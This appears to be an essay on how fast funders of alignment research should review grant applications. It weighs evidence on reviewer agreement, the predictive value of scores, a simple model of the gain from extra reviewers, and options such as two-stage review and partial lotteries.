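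Reviewers agreed even less in experiments with NIH applications. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used 412 scientists' reviews of 48 proposals. They estimated that the average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

In another experiment, 43 reviewers followed NIH procedures to assess 25 applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that their agreement before discussion was 0.08 on a similar scale. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Panel members had persuaded each other without moving closer to other panels' decisions. Since applicants wait months for a panel to meet, this is a good reason for a fast funder to skip the meeting.

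Both experiments used only proposals that the NIH eventually funded, which makes agreement between reviewers harder to find. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using scores for all 72 applications to a biomedical programme. Over the whole set, reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best-rated applications, the estimate fell, sometimes to zero, although the scores had not changed. Telling strong applications from weak ones is easier than ranking the strong ones, and a funder that accepts 2% of its applicants needs reviewers to do both.

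*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of the gap, because two reviewers who each rejected most applications at random would also agree on most rejections.

Disagreement on this scale changes many decisions. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have been denied funding with different reviewers. Reviews are no more consistent in machine learning, the field closest to alignment. The NeurIPS conference has twice given a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in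 *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*.

### What a long proposal adds

A fast funder also gives its reviewers less to read. The Dutch Research Council tested how much this matters in a 2018 competition for awards of €800,000 in the social sciences and humanities. It recruited a second set of panellists and gave about half of them full proposals and the rest only each applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary.

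Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, compared the judgements of panellists given the full text and panellists given the summary with those of the regular panel. Panellists with the full text agreed with the regular panel about which of two applications was better 58.9% of the time, and those with the summary agreed 55.2% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

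The result gives limited support for short forms. Even panellists who had read everything barely agreed with each other, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from the full text. It also measured agreement with another panel, not which group chose better research.

The time saved for applicants is much more certain. Simsek and colleagues cite a survey in which academics at top US universities spent about 8% of their working time on grant proposals. The founders of the COVID-era Fast Grants reported in Future that 57% of the recipients who answered their survey said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

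In a competitive call, applicants can spend more time on proposals than the grants pay for in research. If OpenAI's 2,700 applicants had each spent 116 hours, as lead investigators do on a US federal proposal, they would have used about 157 years of full-time work. Fifty awards of $200,000 might pay for 50 to 100 years of a researcher's time. If each applicant had instead filled in a two-hour form, the total would have been less than three years.

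### Do high scores lead to good research?

Agreement is useful only if reviewers agree on the right projects. The largest set of records on this covers more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. The reviewers had apparently learned something that wasn't on the applicant's CV.

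In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded half of these grants by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top 20% and let chance or the agency's priorities decide which of those to fund.

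The 1% figure understates how useful the scores are. Citations vary so much that hardly anything could predict them for a single grant, but a funder cares about the average across its whole portfolio. In the same data, a score ten points better was associated with about 96 more citations, compared with a median of about 128 per grant. Some of that difference may be spurious, because citations per paper rose over the period while the NIH became stricter about which scores it funded.

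All of these projects were funded, so they cannot show what the rejected ones would have achieved. Wang avoided this problem by studying conference papers, which often appear elsewhere and collect citations after a rejection. The study covers 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted with room for 10% more papers. Those with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random selection would have. The scores therefore contained some information even about rejected papers, but not much.

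### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how much extra reviewing might be worth. It uses the size of OpenAI's call but invented values for the research, so it cannot show what OpenAI gained or lost. In the model, a funder chooses the 50 of 2,700 applications with the highest average scores, and project quality follows a bell curve.

1. On any bell-shaped measure, the best 50 of 2,700 are on average 2.45 standard deviations above the mean. Statisticians call this number the selection intensity.
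2. The funder sees only scores, which partly reflect quality and partly the reviewers' errors. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average score of k reviewers correlates with quality by

   correlation = √(kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

3. The expected quality of the winners is this correlation multiplied by 2.45.
4. To turn quality into value, suppose that an average project is worth 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The winners are then worth 1 + 0.5 × correlation × 2.45 on average.

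With a reliability of 0.3, in the middle of the usual range, a lottery among all applicants would give an average value of 1.

| Reviewers per application | Correlation with quality | Winners' quality, in standard deviations above average | Winners' average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.21 | 2.10 |

Even a single reviewer does far better than a lottery, and each further reviewer adds less than the one before. Ten reviewers instead of three raise the value of the winners by about 10%. If research loses 2% of its value with every month of delay, a wait of about 4.5 months cancels the gain:

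2.10 × 0.98^4.5 ≈ 1.92

The 50 readers in the earlier example would need nine or ten weeks to give every application seven more readings. On these assumptions the wait would be worthwhile, since the funder would lose about 4% of the value and gain 10%. If the applications sat in a queue for an extra year instead, the funder would lose more than 20% and gain nothing.

The 2% is a guess, and the rate would differ between projects. For an experiment on one particular model, 10% a month may be more realistic, and the gain from ten reviewers would then disappear in under four weeks. A mathematical result may lose almost nothing.

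The COVID-era founders doubted that more reviewing would have changed many of their decisions. In the model, adding seven reviewers to the first three replaces about 27 of the 50 winners, because so many applications have nearly the same score near the cut-off, but the replacements are only slightly better on average. The founders were probably wrong about how many decisions would change, but closer to right about how much the results would have improved. At their acceptance rate of 4%, using three readers instead of one would have raised the value of the winners by about 14%. In the spring of 2020, a month or two of delay could easily have reduced the grants' value by more than that.

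### When the assumptions change

The next table repeats the comparison between three reviewers and ten under different assumptions. In every row, an average project is worth 1 and value falls by 2% a month.

| Assumption | Value with three | Value with ten | Gain | Delay that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.92 | 2.10 | 10% | 4.5 months |
| Low reliability | 1.55 | 1.83 | 18% | 8 months |
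| Weak link between scores and value | 1.23 | 1.28 | 4% | 2 months |
| A few projects hold much of the value | 4.90 | 6.37 | 30% | 13 months |
| A few projects hold much of the value, and the link is weak | 1.56 | 1.70 | 9% | 4 months |

Extra reviewers are more useful when individual reviews are unreliable. Forscher and colleagues' figure of 0.2 for the reliability of an average of three reviews implies about 0.08 for a single review. An average of three such reviews still contains a lot of noise, and adding seven more removes much of it.

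The model's weakest assumption is that reviewers' shared opinion of an application matches its true value. If it did, three reviewers' scores would explain about 22% of the variation in value among the top fifth of applications. Fang and colleagues found about 1% when they used citations to measure value. To match their result, the model would need a correlation of only about 0.25 between the shared opinion and value. Ten reviewers would then measure the shared opinion very accurately, but that opinion would be a poor guide to value. Since citations are also a poor measure of value, the true correlation may be higher.

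The opposite adjustment assumes that a few projects are worth far more than the rest. For these cases the table uses a skewed (lognormal) distribution in which the best tenth of projects hold 39% of the total value. The winners' average value is then Φ(correlation − 2.09) ÷ 0.0185, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Missing one outstanding project now loses as much value as missing many ordinary ones, so the funder can justify waiting longer.

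Funders in the field do think value is concentrated this way. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by a part-time manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, quotes another grantmaker who believed that more than half of their impact came from the best quarter of their grants.

In alignment research, it is probably true both that a few projects produce most of the value and that review scores predict value poorly, because nobody can yet test whether a method will work on systems more capable than people. The adjustments for these two features nearly cancel out, so the model again gives a gain of about 10% and a break-even delay of about four months. This could justify several more weeks of reading, but not the long waits of ordinary grants.

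### One enthusiast or three mild supporters

Suppose one application scores 9, 4 and 4 out of ten and another scores 6, 6 and 6. The second ranks higher on average, by 6.0 to 5.7, but the first ranks higher under the COVID-era champion rule because of its 9.

In the model, averaging is the right choice. All reviewers are equally prone to error, so a lone 9 is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. This changes if the enthusiast knows more than the others. If her score counts w times as much as each of theirs, her favourite wins when

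(9w + 4 + 4) ÷ (w + 2) > 6, or w > 1⅓

so a funder needs to trust her only a third more than each of her colleagues. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, give another reason to be wary of averages, which is that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

Wang tested the idea on the rejected ICLR papers. One rule picked the papers whose highest score stood out most from the second highest, after adjusting for the average. These papers did no better than randomly chosen papers, and ranked 7.75 percentile points lower for citations than the papers with the highest average scores. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with identical average scores, where only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference in citations was close to zero.

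Simply ranking papers by their highest score worked almost as well as averaging, however, beating the lottery by 5.6 points compared with 6.6 for the average. This is presumably because a paper that one reviewer loves usually gets decent marks from the others too. A fast funder therefore loses little by backing projects that one reviewer loves, so long as it does not count the other reviewers' dislike in a project's favour.

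These results concern average citations, but supporters of the champion rule hope for rare breakthroughs. Wang acknowledges that the analysis cannot settle whether the rule finds more of them. Reviewers' enthusiasm was also inferred from their scores, and a reviewer who could rescue only one project might choose more carefully. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer rescue one project in a grant programme since 2017, so its records could be a better test.

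There is little other evidence. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* studied the 227 successful applications out of 2,063 and found no link between disagreement and citations, according to Wang. But an application with one admirer and several critics would usually have failed, so the sample would not include it. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, programme directors favour proposals that divide the reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. For now, the best argument for a champion is speed, since one person with a budget can decide in an afternoon.

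### What the model leaves out

In the model, reviewers' errors are independent and so cancel out in the average, but shared prejudices would not, and the most likely one concerns the applicant's reputation. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about anything else on the NIH's form. They suggested this was because publications and past grants are easy to count. Agreement about a proposal's significance was so low that it would take at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5.

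A reviewer with five minutes will rely on whatever is easiest to judge. This may help explain why so many of the COVID-era grants went to famous universities, and it is a particular problem for programmes that want newcomers. Adding reviewers could make it worse if they all trust the same universities, because their combined scores would favour those universities more consistently. A funder could hide names and institutions while reviewers score the idea, then reveal them when it considers whether the applicant can do the work. The second step matters because *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* attributes most rejections of relevant projects to doubts about the person or their fit with the project.

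Fast funders also give little feedback. The same grantmaker, who enjoys giving feedback, concluded that it is rarely worth the time, because a few comments seldom turn a weak project into an excellent one and applicants may take passing remarks too seriously. Spending 15 minutes on feedback for each of OpenAI's roughly 2,650 rejected applicants would have taken about 660 hours. The whole review would have taken 720 hours if the 18 people credited in OpenAI's announcement had each spent 40 hours on it. But without reasons for a rejection, beginners cannot tell whether to improve the proposal or give up. Giving feedback to only the 100 rejected applicants who came closest would take 25 hours.

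A hurried reviewer may also miss a project that could do harm. In alignment, this might be a new way to defeat safety training, or a method that makes models more capable without making them much safer. Suppose one of the 50 winners in the starting case destroys as much value as ten average projects create. The average then falls by about 0.24, which is more than the 0.18 that seven extra reviewers would add. The grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund thinks long investigations are worthwhile mainly for such cases, where a grant could turn out very good or very bad. There are few enough of these cases that a funder can refer them to a specialist and still answer everyone else quickly.

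### When applications cost almost nothing to write

A language model can now produce a plausible two-page proposal in minutes, so even a long form does little to deter casual applicants. Funders may see applications rise as submissions to machine-learning conferences have. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, a rise that the journal *Science* links to AI, as Arbuzov and colleagues note.

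More applications can help a funder by giving it more to choose from, but only if its capacity to read them keeps up. Suppose the 2,700 applications in the model double to 5,400, with the same average quality and the same total reviewer hours. Each application then gets 1.5 readings on average instead of three, and the value of the 50 winners falls from 1.92 to about 1.84.

Since 25 September 2025, the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any lead investigator, with exceptions for training and conference grants, according to Ohio State University. UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications* reports that the NIH set the limit after some investigators submitted large numbers of applications. The agency also does not consider applications that AI has substantially developed to be the applicant's original ideas. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits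 for AI and Submissions* lists both rules as still in force.

A cap stops one person from sending 40 applications, but it doesn't help when thousands of people send one each. ICLR has limited authors to 20 papers for 2027, yet fewer than 0.2% of its authors had exceeded that number in the previous cycle. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a much stricter limit of two papers per lead author, which saved 24% of reviewing hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

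They also simulated a rule that ICLR introduced for authors who had never published at a major venue. The rule saved only about 4% of the hours, and 76% of the papers it blocked came from the newest authors, who made up 29% of the pool. A similar rule would defeat the purpose of an alignment programme meant to attract newcomers.

Funders will find it hard to prove that someone used AI to write a proposal, and they can learn less about an applicant from fluent writing than they once could. They can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a small result with the code behind it or a ten-minute call with each finalist. They can also use AI for the first reading, but its decisions are hard to check. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* points out that low agreement among human reviewers limits how closely any other system can match them. If an AI screen disagrees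 with a panel, it may be wrong, or it may disagree only as much as a second panel would.

### Quick ways to choose better

Reviewing in two stages gives a funder most of the benefit of extra reviewers for a small part of the work. Suppose three people read each of the 2,700 applications, and seven more read only the 200 rated highest. This takes 1,400 additional readings instead of 18,900 and raises the winners' average value from 1.92 to about 2.08, roughly nine-tenths of the gain from having ten reviewers for every application. At an hour per reading, the 50 readers could finish the second stage in less than a week. The Alignment Project's two stages took much longer, partly because finalists had to write a new proposal.

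Arbuzov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for conferences. In their simulation, an AI system removes unsound papers, researchers who submitted other papers rank short summaries of the rest, and only about 30% of papers get a full reading. This takes a little over half of the current reviewing hours and accepts 95.5% of papers that rank in the top 3–10%, compared with 74% today. The design assumes that judging a summary is as informative as a full review, which nobody has tested for these conferences, although the Dutch experiment offers some support. Authors whose papers are rejected early get no written review.

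A funder can also start with small grants and renew the most promising. With $10 million, it could give 100 researchers $20,000 each and then give 44 of them another $180,000, instead of making 50 full grants of $200,000. In the starting case, even if the first few months revealed each project's quality perfectly, choosing better projects would barely make up for completing six fewer. If a few projects hold much of the value, the same perfect information would let the funder achieve nearly a fifth more than it would with full grants. Real progress reports are less informative, especially in alignment, but they should help most with applicants who have no track record. Renewals also have to be quick, or the researchers will have found other jobs.

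*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have drawn lots among proposals above a quality threshold. It criticises these draws because they can fund a proposal while a clearly stronger one gets nothing. In the starting case, drawing 50 winners from the best 200 proposals would lower the winners' average value from 1.92 to 1.71.

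A narrower draw lowers the average much less. If the funder accepts the top 30 outright and draws the other 20 from the next 60, it falls only to about 1.90. Reviewers save the time they would have spent debating nearly equal applications, and less famous applicants near the cutoff get the same chance as everyone else there.

The draw would also create a fair comparison group, which neither the COVID-era founders nor OpenAI had. The 20 winners and 40 losers would differ only by luck, so a funder could follow all 60 for two years and compare how many did the research with and without a grant. With so few people, only a large difference would stand out, such as 16 of the 20 winners finishing their projects compared with 16 of the 40 losers. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence of what the grants achieved than asking the winners.
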